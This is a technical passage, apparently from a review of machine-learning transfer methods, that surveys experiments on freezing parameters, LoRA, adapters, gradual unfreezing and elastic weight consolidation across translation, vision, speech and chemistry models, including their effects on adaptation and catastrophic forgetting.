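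A transformer trained from scratch scored 14.5, while NLLB-200 scored 47.3 when Ntohsi and colleagues marked Limbum sentences with its Swahili language tag. In a second version, they gave Limbum its own tag and initialized its embedding to the average of the embeddings for three related languages. For the first 1,000 steps, a little over two passes through the data, they froze everything except this embedding and the cross-attention in the last decoder layer. They then trained the whole model, which scored 46.7.

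The parent model added more than 32 points, while the version with the freezing phase did no better than the one without it. Ntohsi and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the marker and the training schedule together, so the experiment can't show what effect the freezing phase had. With only 707 training pairs, the second version scored 20.4, more than the network trained from scratch on ten times as many pairs.

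For language models with billions of parameters, the most common form of freezing is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a parent weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable change to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while A and B with a rank of 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. Every entry of W can change, but only in coordinated patterns, whereas a mask leaves some entries completely free and fixes the rest.

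*Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on health, biology, legal and parliamentary texts. BLEU rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of trained parameters, so training a small fraction of them gave scores close to those of full fine-tuning. This agrees with the patent experiments, in which training the encoder alone could produce most of the improvement.

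A new language may need a larger change to a model than a new subject does. *Soro* (2026), which adapts Google's Gemma 3 models to Tajik, uses fairly high LoRA ranks of 64 and 128 for that reason. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), full training on Basque text lowered the perplexity of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 23.64 to 3.58. LoRA, which freezes the original weights, lowered it to 3.68. Full training scored 28.89 on Basque tasks and LoRA scored 28.03, so freezing the weights gave no improvement over full training. Full training on a mixture of Basque and English text did better than both, with a perplexity of 3.35 and a task score of 34.14.

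Some comparisons don't isolate the effect of freezing. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) used several models to sort Bashkir documents into two classes. A frozen model of 8 billion parameters with low-rank adapters scored 0.736 to 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fully fine-tuned model of 278 million parameters scored 0.653. Arabov and Khaybullina point out that the two models also differ in size and architecture. The larger model might have done just as well with full fine-tuning.

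A better controlled comparison comes from Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*. They adapted three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to 12 languages, including Welsh, Georgian and Nepali, and trained only the weights of units that were mostly active for the language in question. To find them, they measured how often each unit in the feed-forward layers was active for each language, rescaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed

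entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share for language k. A unit that is active only for Welsh has an entropy of 0, while a unit that is equally active for all 12 languages has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. They kept units with low entropy that were also active often enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left between 0.18% of the parameters for Georgian and 0.92% for Welsh.

Training these weights on up to 100 million tokens gave better average results on the new languages than full fine-tuning, LoRA, or training an equally large random set of units. The comparison with random units is the most informative because both runs trained the same number of parameters at the same learning rate, so the benefit must have come from choosing the right units, as it did in the regression. Full fine-tuning may have done worse partly because it had not finished learning, since it used a learning rate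 ten times lower to keep training stable and every method made only one pass through the data.

Gurgurov and colleagues found most of their language-specific units in the upper layers, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where to train. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, they continued training Qwen3-0.6B on Chinese text and tested it on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. The model scored 29.4% when they trained only the half of its layers nearest the input, 26.6% when they trained the whole model, and 25.4% when they trained only the half nearest the output.

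The Chinese result is weak evidence for any rule about layers. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so the exam scores show almost no learning in two of the three models, and the best model was only about four points above chance. Wu and colleagues also split the model at its midpoint without testing other boundaries. The two studies differ in model size, languages and training data, and neither includes a test of the other's mask.

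## Freezing experiments with images, text classification and scientific data

Most of the translation networks could reuse every part of their parent, including the output layer, but an image classifier usually needs a new, randomly initialized output layer for its new labels. Frozen layers are then combined with untrained ones, and experiments with images show that this can either help or hurt.

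### Layers copied between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, studied transfer one layer at a time. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two tasks, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer network on each task. Then they copied the first n layers of a trained network into a new one, filled the remaining layers with random values, and trained the new network on task B. In some runs they froze the copied layers, and in others they trained them along with the rest.

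As a control, they copied layers from the network that had already learned B, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B again. The frozen layers already suited the task, and combining them with the original upper layers would have reproduced the original network. Freezing therefore added no bias, and accuracy should have returned to the original 62.5%. It did with one or two frozen layers, but it fell short with three to five, most clearly with four and five. With six or seven, it nearly recovered.

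Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to fragile co-adaptation between neighbouring layers. Because these layers learn together, a unit in the fourth layer may be useful only in a particular combination that the fifth layer has learned to compute. If the fifth layer restarts from random values while the fourth is frozen, it has to relearn that combination without any adjustment in the fourth. When the frozen layers extend nearly to the output, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which seems to be easy. The drop disappeared when the copied layers were trained too.

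This drawback of freezing does not appear in the regression in the earlier section, because least squares always finds the best values for the free weights. In a deep network, gradient descent can fail to find a good solution even when one exists. The translation experiments mostly avoided the problem because their unfrozen parts started from the parent model's values, which already fitted the frozen ones.

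Transfer from A to B caused a further loss because some features were specific to A. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly and the third slightly less well, but accuracy dropped more with four to seven frozen layers. Comparison with the control showed that the loss came mostly from broken co-adaptation around the middle of the network and from specialised features near the output. The loss was also larger when the tasks were less alike. With seven frozen layers, accuracy dropped by 8% when the classes were split at random and by 25% when one task consisted of man-made things and the other of natural ones.

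Fine-tuning the copied layers improved results over training on B from scratch by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. Longer training can't explain this, because the control networks trained for just as long and did not improve in the same way.

Freezing had little chance to help in this experiment because there was little overfitting to prevent with hundreds of thousands of child examples. In a separate test, Yosinski and colleagues raised the number of training photographs per class from 1,000 to 1,300. Accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.2%, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting only slightly. They recommended freezing when the child dataset is small and the copied layers have many parameters, but did not test that advice.

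### A random final layer can damage good features

An extreme form of freezing trains only the new final layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared this with full fine-tuning on six image tasks. They tested each child model on new images of the kind it had trained on (familiar data) and on images of a different kind (shifted data). For example, one network learned to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and its shifted test used brown bears and polar bears.

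| What trains on the child data | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Final layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Final layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Compared with full fine-tuning, training only the final layer lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on familiar data and raised it by 6.9 points on shifted data. The largest gain came from networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, which scored 79.7% with only the final layer trained and 55.5% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better where the shifted images closely resembled the training images, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% in one case.

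The random start of the final layer explains this, and a network with three weights can illustrate it. Suppose the output is v · (b1·x1 + b2·x2), where b1 and b2 belong to the parent's feature layer and v is the new final layer. The correct output is x1 + x2. The parent has learned perfect features, b1 = b2 = 1, so only v = 1 is left to learn. The child data contain a single input, (1, 0), with target 1.

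If only v trains, it moves to 1 and the network is right for every input. In full fine-tuning, v and b1 change together until v · b1 = 1, while b2 stays at 1 because its input is 0. With very small steps, b1² − v² keeps its starting value throughout, which determines where training ends:

| Starting value of v | Final v | Final b1 | Output for the unseen input (0, 1), where 1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
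| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 2.85 |

Each network fits the training example exactly. In the network where v starts at 2, b1 shrinks to compensate, and the feature layer no longer treats the two inputs alike. This damage can't show up on the child data, because they contain nothing in the second direction.

Early stopping doesn't solve this, because v never passes through 1 on the way from 2 to 1.82. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with good parent features, then tested it on real networks. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the final layer alone. In the regression, however, early stopping removed most of the advantage of freezing.

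Their remedy was to freeze the parent's layers while training the new final layer, then unfreeze everything and fine-tune the whole network. In the example, this corresponds to the row where v starts at 1, which leaves b1 nothing to correct. In one of the image tasks, the network's features moved about 20 times less under this method than under ordinary fine-tuning. The method had the highest average on both kinds of test data and took about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar satellite images, however, it scored 51.8%, against 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

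Freezing here is meant to protect the features from damage at the start of training. It is temporary, so it does not reduce the number of parameters that are eventually trained. The training sets ranged from 20,000 examples to more than a million, so Kumar and colleagues argue that a shortage of data can't be the main reason for the results on shifted images.

The sketches were the only task on which training the final layer alone also beat full fine-tuning on familiar data, by 89.4% to 84.5%. The researchers suggest that the fairly small training set may be the reason. They also cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which training only the final layer could win with very few examples, but full fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

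The benefit also depends on the parent, as it did in the regression. When Kumar and colleagues used a parent with poorer features, full fine-tuning could do better even on shifted data.

### The best layers to train depend on what has changed

Both of these experiments froze the layers near the input and trained those near the output, as is usual. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the opposite is sometimes better. They divided image networks into three or four blocks plus a final layer, trained one of these parts at a time and froze the rest. The child tasks had the same labels as the parent tasks, so the networks could keep their trained final layer.

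The child tasks fell into three groups, according to what had changed. In the first, the images were corrupted, for example by noise or blur. In the second, the classes were the same but contained different members, such as other kinds of vegetable. In the third, the link between features and labels had changed. The simplest case in this group only renumbered the labels, so that class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8, and so on.

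| What changed | Full fine-tuning (%) | Best single part (%) | Where the best part was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images corrupted | 79.9 | 82.8 | Nearest the input |
| New members of each class | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| Labels renumbered | 85.9 | 93.8 | Final layer |

Training only the best part of the network beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks in the main comparison, by 0.4 to 7.9 points. Two tasks with natural changes in the data also fitted this pattern. On microscope images from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, training only the input embedding of a transformer gave 95.6%, against 92.3% for training the whole network. On satellite images from other regions, training only the last three attention blocks gave 44.9%, against 38.9% for the whole network.

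In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained network, then retrained different parts. Because they had chosen which part to damage, they knew which frozen values were still right. With noise in the first block, accuracy reached 92.5% after retraining only that block, 87.8% after retraining the whole network, and 33.7% after retraining only the final layer. When the damage was elsewhere, retraining only the damaged part beat retraining the whole network by less than one percentage point, so most of the evidence that extra training does harm comes from the first block.

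Their mathematical argument uses a two-layer network. If every child input is a distorted version of a parent input, and the distortion can be reversed, then the first layer can learn to undo it and the last layer needs no change. If the inputs are the same but every answer is multiplied by a constant, changing the last layer is enough. They also proved that in some cases training the first layer alone reaches zero error on new data while full fine-tuning never does, because full fine-tuning changes the last layer to fit a few new directions and makes the network's answers worse in others. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem, but here the solution is to freeze the final layer.

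The Estonian translation results fit this pattern, since freezing the block that handled the new language always did the most harm. The pattern may also help explain why studies of language models disagree about which layers to train, but those studies didn't sort their tasks by kind of change.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of child data for the corrupted images. Training only the first block was useful even with one image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew. The variance argument predicts this pattern, and few other freezing experiments test for it.

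Finding the best part takes one training run for each candidate and a development set to compare them. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut that needs only one run. For each group of weights they computed

relative gradient = length of the gradient / length of the weights

and gave a higher learning rate to groups with a larger value, on the guess that these had more to learn from the child task. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks, by at most 1.8 points, but it did not quite match the best single part.

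### Unfreezing and freezing in stages

The set of frozen parameters can also change during training. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, introduced gradual unfreezing to stop a small language model from losing what it had learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia. They first trained only the new classifier layers at the top, then unfroze the next layer down after each pass through the data until the whole network was training. They compared this with other ways of training the classifier, using film reviews, short questions and news articles. The figures are error rates, so lower is better.

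| Method | Reviews (25,000 examples) | Questions (5,500) | News (120,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rates near the input | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing, lower learning rates near the input | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| The same, with a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

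In Howard and Ruder's experiments, gradual unfreezing alone did no better than full fine-tuning on two of the three tasks. Most of the improvement came from the learning rates. They divided the rate by 2.6 for each layer closer to the input, so layers near the input moved less without being frozen. With those rates, gradual unfreezing helped on the two smaller datasets and hurt on the largest. The gains were tiny. They measured error on a tenth of the training data, so the 0.35-point gain on the question task corresponds to about two questions. They also didn't report full fine-tuning with both learning-rate changes, so their results don't show how much gradual unfreezing added to the complete method.

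Their results contain direct evidence of overfitting. On the film reviews, full fine-tuning reached its lowest validation error after the first pass through the data, and the error then rose. With the complete method, the error stayed level or fell until late in training. Training only the last layer underfitted, as it never completely fitted even the training examples.

Lee and colleagues later tested gradual unfreezing on their seven image tasks, starting at the output end of the network. It scored 0.2 to 3.7 points below full fine-tuning on every task.

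Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos*, reversed the order and froze layers as training went on. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the child task was to identify the instruments visible in a video frame. The method first trains the new final layer for three passes through the data, as in Kumar's remedy. It then unfreezes everything, computes Lee's relative gradient for each layer after each pass, and sets the learning rates in proportion. If three layers have relative gradients of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, they train at 100%, 40% and 20% of the base rate. In the best version, the method then permanently freezes the 40% of still-active layers with the smallest relative gradients, and the cycle repeats until the validation score stops improving.

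On videos of cataract surgery, gradual freezing reached a mean AUC of 96.78, compared with 94.43 for full fine-tuning. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the network scores a random frame containing an instrument higher than a random frame without one. The gain was smaller on videos of gallbladder operations, where mean average precision, another score out of 100, rose from 95.41 to 96.21 with one network design and from 95.06 to 95.73 with another.

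The cataract result is probably not due to chance, since the gap is more than four times the larger of the two reported spreads over repeated runs. But Davila and colleagues ran no significance test and trained each network only three times. The gain is also hard to attribute to freezing, because the method combines it with a head start for the final layer and a separate learning rate for each layer. Adjusting the learning rates alone gave only a marginal improvement on the cataract videos, so the other parts of the method probably matter, but they did not test the full method without freezing. They also did not vary the number of videos.

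The layers nearest the input and the final layer trained longest, while the middle layers froze early. This agrees with Lee's account, since operating theatres look unlike the photographs in ImageNet and the labels are new. Freezing layers by habit is also risky, since training only the final layer gave the worst result of all the methods on the gallbladder videos.

### Speech recognition with ten hours of recordings

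Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2024), in *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization*, tested freezing when the child task has little training data. Their parent models had learned from unlabelled speech by filling in hidden stretches of audio. The child task was to transcribe English, with ten hours of recordings for training. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words of the correct transcript, and averaged it over six test sets.

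| What trains | Data2Vec (90 million parameters) | XLSR-53 (317 million) |
|---|---|---|
| New top layers only | 33.4 | over 100 |
| Whole network | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| Everything but the layers that first process the sound | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| New top layers first, then whole network | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| Low-rank adapters on frozen weights | 24.8 | 26.8 |

Freezing the whole parent was the worst choice, even with so few recordings. Filling in hidden audio is a different task from writing down words, so the parent's values were probably too far from what transcription needs. Milder forms of freezing did as well as full fine-tuning or better on average. The largest gains came on a crowd-sourced collection with varied accents and recording conditions, where the adapters cut XLSR's error rate from 60.7 to 50.8. On recordings similar to the training data, they cut it only from 28.9 to 26.7.

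Zaiem and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 hours of Danish, and the adapters again beat full fine-tuning. The two-step method did not consistently help. With XLSR, it lowered the error on crowd-sourced Danish speech from 30.4 to 28.9, but with both parent models it did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on speech like the training data.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists now use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, instead of running slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The parent models learn from large databases of materials, while the child datasets can contain only a few dozen calculations, so freezing should have a good chance of helping.

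Grandel, Benner and George (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties*, fine-tuned a separate model for each of 53 materials and varied the number of training structures. Ten new structures were enough to clearly improve on the parent model. The number of frozen layers had so little effect on the errors that the researchers dropped freezing from the rest of the study. Freezing also saved little time because the training sets were so small.

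The method that did best in Grandel and colleagues' study holds the parent weights fixed, adds a trainable change to each one, and applies weight decay only to the changes. Since these changes measure the distance from the parent, this is in effect the L2-SP penalty described earlier. When they used the models to predict how atoms vibrate, the median error in the frequencies was 0.05 terahertz with this method, 0.06 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.27 for the parent. The difference between the two fine-tuning methods is small, and they were run in different software packages, so other settings may have contributed.

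In *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of fine-tuning, two of which froze layers. With 10% of the 963 training structures for salt water, the typical force error was 43.8 meV/Å for full fine-tuning, 44.2 for one freezing method and 52.6 for the other. Low-rank adapters had the lowest error, 41.5, but results varied by about 5 between repeated runs, so of these methods only the second freezing method had a clearly higher error.

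The force error is also an incomplete test. A network trained from scratch on the same structures had a force error of 42.4, slightly lower than with full fine-tuning, but it failed to reproduce how water molecules are arranged around chloride ions. All the fine-tuned networks came close to reproducing this arrangement, though the two with frozen layers were slightly less accurate than the others.

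In these experiments, the training setup mattered more than the choice of frozen layers. The models add a fixed energy for each chemical element to their predictions. When Tompa and colleagues estimated these energies poorly for a battery material, force errors were two to three times as large, whether they trained the whole network or only adapters. The quality of the parent model also mattered more than most differences between methods. If such a setting is wrong, a freezing experiment may therefore mainly measure how much the error affects each method.

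Freezing did help prevent one kind of error that the usual test scores miss. Atoms should repel each other strongly when they are very close, but few training structures contain such atoms. Tompa and colleagues generated random arrangements of sodium and chlorine atoms and let each model move the atoms to where it predicted the lowest energy. Full fine-tuning often left "holes", places where the model wrongly predicted attraction at very short distances. Freezing everything except the layers that turn features into energies prevented this. Training from scratch and freezing fewer layers, so that some of the early layers kept training, were among the methods that produced the most holes.

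More child data made the problem worse for the methods that didn't mix old examples into training, even as their scores on ordinary test structures improved. The holes caused no visible trouble in simulations at moderate temperatures. They matter in searches for unknown materials, which deliberately try arrangements unlike those in the training data.

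## Experiments that freeze parameters to keep the old skill

Experimenters freeze parameters to keep the parent skill, train the network on the child task, and then test it on both tasks. McCloskey and Cohen's early attempt failed, but modern networks have many more parts to freeze.

### Freezing one part of a translation model

Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers mainly on news and then on a narrower subject in the same two languages. The second phase used Chinese-English laws (206,000 sentence pairs), English-French biomedical texts (53,000) or English-German spoken language (194,000). In some runs they froze one part of the network and trained the rest, and in others they trained only one part.

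Freezing a single part usually made little difference to either the news score or the child score. Freezing the output layer, however, preserved news translation better than freezing any other part and did not lower the child score.

Thompson and colleagues had already found that freezing one part of the network hardly affects the child score, because the other parts compensate. But in compensating, those parts also change how the network translates news, which hurts the parent task.

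The runs that trained a single part of the network show the same conflict. Training only the embeddings kept the news score, but the network learned little about the new subject. Training only the feed-forward layers led to much better adaptation but also more forgetting.

Gu and Feng also estimated each parameter's importance to news translation. They multiplied each unit's activation by its gradient, took the absolute value and averaged over the training data. This approximates how much the loss would change without that unit. The most important parameters moved furthest during child training, which is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that child updates concentrate in the directions to which the parent loss is most sensitive. Gu and Feng suggested freezing some of these parameters but left testing this to future work.

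### Training only the cross-attention

Gheini, Ren and May (2021), in *Cross-Attention is All You Need*, changed one of the languages rather than the subject matter. They adapted a French-English transformer, trained on 5.3 million sentence pairs, to six child tasks. They randomly initialized the new language's embeddings and kept the shared language's embeddings frozen. They then compared three choices of which parameters to train. Cross-attention is the part of the decoder that draws on the encoder's output.

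| Child task | No parent | New embeddings | New embeddings and cross-attention | New embeddings and whole encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 29.0 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
| Japanese to English | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| German to English | 30.8 | 32.4 | 35.0 | 36.2 |
| Hausa to English | 5.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| French to Spanish | 24.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| French to German | 18.5 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 21.4 |

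Freezing everything except the new embeddings and the cross-attention lowered BLEU by about one point on average, and by two at most. It reduced the share of parameters trained from 75% to 17%.

To measure forgetting, Gheini and colleagues put the original French and English embeddings back into three of the child networks and tested them on French-English again. The parent had scored 35.0, and the network fully retrained to write Spanish scored 0.2. In all three cases, the network that had trained only its cross-attention kept more of its French-English skill than the fully retrained one, and the difference was especially large for Spanish.

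Kocmi's English-to-Czech network also collapsed when its output language changed, but it may simply have been producing Gujarati. That explanation fits poorly here because this network had its English output vocabulary back. More likely, its retrained decoder produced internal patterns that no longer matched the English vectors.

Freezing also changed what the new embeddings learned. Gheini and colleagues looked up the nearest French vector for each of 2,025 German word pieces. It belonged to a correct translation 55% of the time when the encoder and decoder were frozen, and 19.7% of the time when they were not. With a frozen encoder, the German vectors have to resemble the French ones that the encoder already handles. The researchers also put the German embeddings into the French-Spanish network and used it to translate German into Spanish. It had a BLEU score of 9.2, compared with 18.3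 for a network trained on 294,000 German-Spanish sentence pairs.

### Words missing from the child data

In October 2026, Han and colleagues proposed a reason why the output layer matters so much for forgetting. In freezing experiments, they had traced a third to a half of the forgetting during Korean training to the output vectors of word pieces that are rare in Korean text.

The output layer has one vector for each word piece. The network scores a piece by taking the dot product of its vector with the current hidden pattern h, and then converts all the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of a piece, the gradient for its vector is

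(p − 1) · h if the piece is the correct next one

p · h if it is not

A piece that never occurs in the child data is never correct, so every training example pushes its score down. During the Korean training, 15,542 word pieces were in this position for one model and 85,143 for another. The pushes are tiny because p is tiny, and under plain gradient descent they might do little harm. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step:

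step = η · m / (s + ε)

Here m is the parameter's average recent gradient, s is the typical size of its gradients, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is always 5 × 10⁻⁸, then m and s are both 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the parameter moves at 83% of the full learning rate η. Adam can therefore move a parameter a long way even when its gradients are tiny, as long as they are consistent.

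Han and colleagues therefore raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. The parameter in the example now moves at 0.05% of the learning rate, while one with gradients of 10⁻⁴ still moves at half the learning rate. In effect, this freezes the vectors about which the child data contain almost no information and lets the others train. Completely freezing the vectors of pieces that occurred fewer than 1,000 times gave similar protection in five models. They let the rest of the network train because most of the learning happens there. Freezing the parameters with larger gradients in that part of the network reduced the improvement on Korean by 9% to 41%.

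They tested the higher ε on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code. The change prevented 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the models, which learned Korean at least as well as they did without it. They excluded the smallest model from this range because it collapsed at its best learning rate.

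The lower end of the range, 43.8% for a 410-million-parameter model, is somewhat optimistic. It is an average of three runs. With six runs the average fell to 32.7%, and the model learned 7% less Korean. In two of the six runs, freezing prevented little forgetting and the model also learned Korean badly.

Counting word pieces can help predict which new datasets will cause more forgetting. Han and colleagues computed the share of positions in the old text where the correct word piece occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on the old text rose by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.51 respectively. The share ranked the new datasets correctly for each model, but it predicted poorly which of two different models would forget more.

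When the child data were English instructions, the higher ε prevented only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% to 45% of it, but also prevented 4% to 15% of the learning. Gu and Feng had found the same conflict between keeping the old skill and learning the new one in those layers. Missing vocabulary may also explain why the output layer mattered in their experiments, since laws and biomedical texts lack many words that are common in news, but nobody has tested this on their networks.

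### Adapters and LoRA

Adapters freeze the parent's parameters and train a few new ones on the child task. Some adapters are extra modules inserted into each layer, while LoRA adds a trained matrix product BA to the frozen weights W₀. Since W₀ never changes, removing BA restores the parent exactly.

While the adapter is active, however, the parent skill can suffer as much as in full fine-tuning. In the two-weight network, child training moved the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1), a change that an adapter could store as (2, 0). Adding the adapter changes the output on the parent example from the correct 2 to 4, and removing it restores the parent answer but makes the child answer wrong. Adapters therefore prevent forgetting when the user knows which task each input belongs to, but one model that has to do both tasks at once can still forget.

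Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured how much the active adapter damages old skills. They trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on code or mathematics. They assessed the old skill by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and elementary science. The LoRA figures below are for rank 256, the highest in their main comparison.

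| Child data | New skill, full fine-tuning (%) | New skill, LoRA (%) | Old skill, full fine-tuning (%) | Old skill, LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematical questions with answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-skill scores are the best reached during training, and the old-skill scores come from the end of training or close to it. On code, LoRA scored 3.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on the new skill and 7.2 points higher on the old one. On mathematical web pages, it scored 9 points lower on the new skill and almost no higher on the old one. Biderman and colleagues also trained the model on about 110,000 programming questions with answers, where LoRA with rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot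 less.

LoRA might forget less than full fine-tuning only because it learns more slowly. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a smaller model, RoBERTa, to the same accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less. With some other learning rates and adapter scales, however, it forgot more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

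Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. These are patterns in the singular value decomposition of a trained weight matrix that rank among the strongest but are unlike any in the parent's matrix. These patterns appeared after LoRA training but almost never after full fine-tuning. When the researchers weakened them, the models recovered much of their old ability and lost little of the new one. This resembles Palit and colleagues' repair, which removed the strongest pattern from the change in each matrix. When Shuttleworth's team trained one model on several tasks in a row, intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA tended to forget earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did.

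Other comparisons have also had mixed results. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports forgetting scores of 6.6 for LoRA and 5.3 for full fine-tuning in one test, where accuracy was equal, and 0.4 and 2.7 respectively in a second test. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, found signs that forgetting sets in abruptly once the added matrices exceed a certain size. The depth of the network has a similar threshold.

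Retraining the same adapter for a second task removes the guarantee that the first task can be restored. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Cross-Lingual Classification*, Koloski, Škrlj and colleagues (2023) trained a multilingual model to detect hate speech in English and then in another language. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The English score fell from 80.8 to 72.9 with full fine-tuning and from 76.5 to 60.9 with an adapter. The adapter also scored lower on the new languages, at 70.0 against 74.5 for full fine-tuning. They used the same initial learning rate for both methods, which may have been too low for the adapter. Keeping a separate adapter for each language, which they note is common practice, would have avoided the forgetting.

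LoRA protects the old skill partly because it normally keeps the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues let that layer train alongside a LoRA adapter on Korean, the rise in the old loss grew from 0.12 to 2.82. Raising ε for the output layer removed 91% of this damage. LoRA's low rank also helps, at least at the high learning rates that suit adapters. In another model, freezing the output layer without LoRA raised the old loss by 5.13 at the adapter's learning rate, compared with 0.06 for LoRA.

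### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, amounts to freezing by degrees. Like L2-SP, it penalizes distance from the parent's values, but it makes important parameters harder to move:

total loss = child loss + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_parent,i)²

F_i estimates how much the parent task depends on parameter i. It is the squared gradient of the log probability that the parent network gives to an answer, averaged over parent examples. The parent loss is nearly flat at the end of parent training, so this average approximates the curvature of the loss, and the penalty is a simplified version of the second-order formula for forgetting.

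A weight with F near zero can move freely, while one with a large F stays close to its parent value. Freezing is the limiting case where F is infinite for the frozen weights and zero for the others.

EWC has one importance value per parameter, so it doesn't account for how parameters act in combination. In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to the parent task, and F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, EWC ends at (2, 1), where the parent output is 3 instead of 2 and the child output is 2 instead of 3. With the full curvature matrix, the penalty would apply only to changes in the sum of the weights, and training would reach (3, −1), which solves both tasks. But the full matrix is far too large to store for a model with billions of parameters.

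Even the simplified version of EWC needs the parent's parameters and an importance value for each one at every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing both sets at two bytes per value adds about 28 gigabytes. EWC also needs parent data at least once to calculate the importance values.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces the computation needed by applying a similar curvature penalty only to the LoRA weights. It estimates the curvature from substitute datasets. The model lost about four percentage points less of its old performance than with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties prevented more forgetting but made the model learn less, or more slowly.

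### Averaging with the parent

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, pulled the child model back towards its parent by averaging the two during training:

new θ = β · θ_parent + (1 − β) · θ

They usually set β to 0.5, so each average moves the model halfway back to the parent, and then they continued training on the child task. If one averaged after every step, the method would be almost the same as a penalty on the distance from the parent. A step with the penalty (λ/2)(θ − θ_parent)² and learning rate η gives

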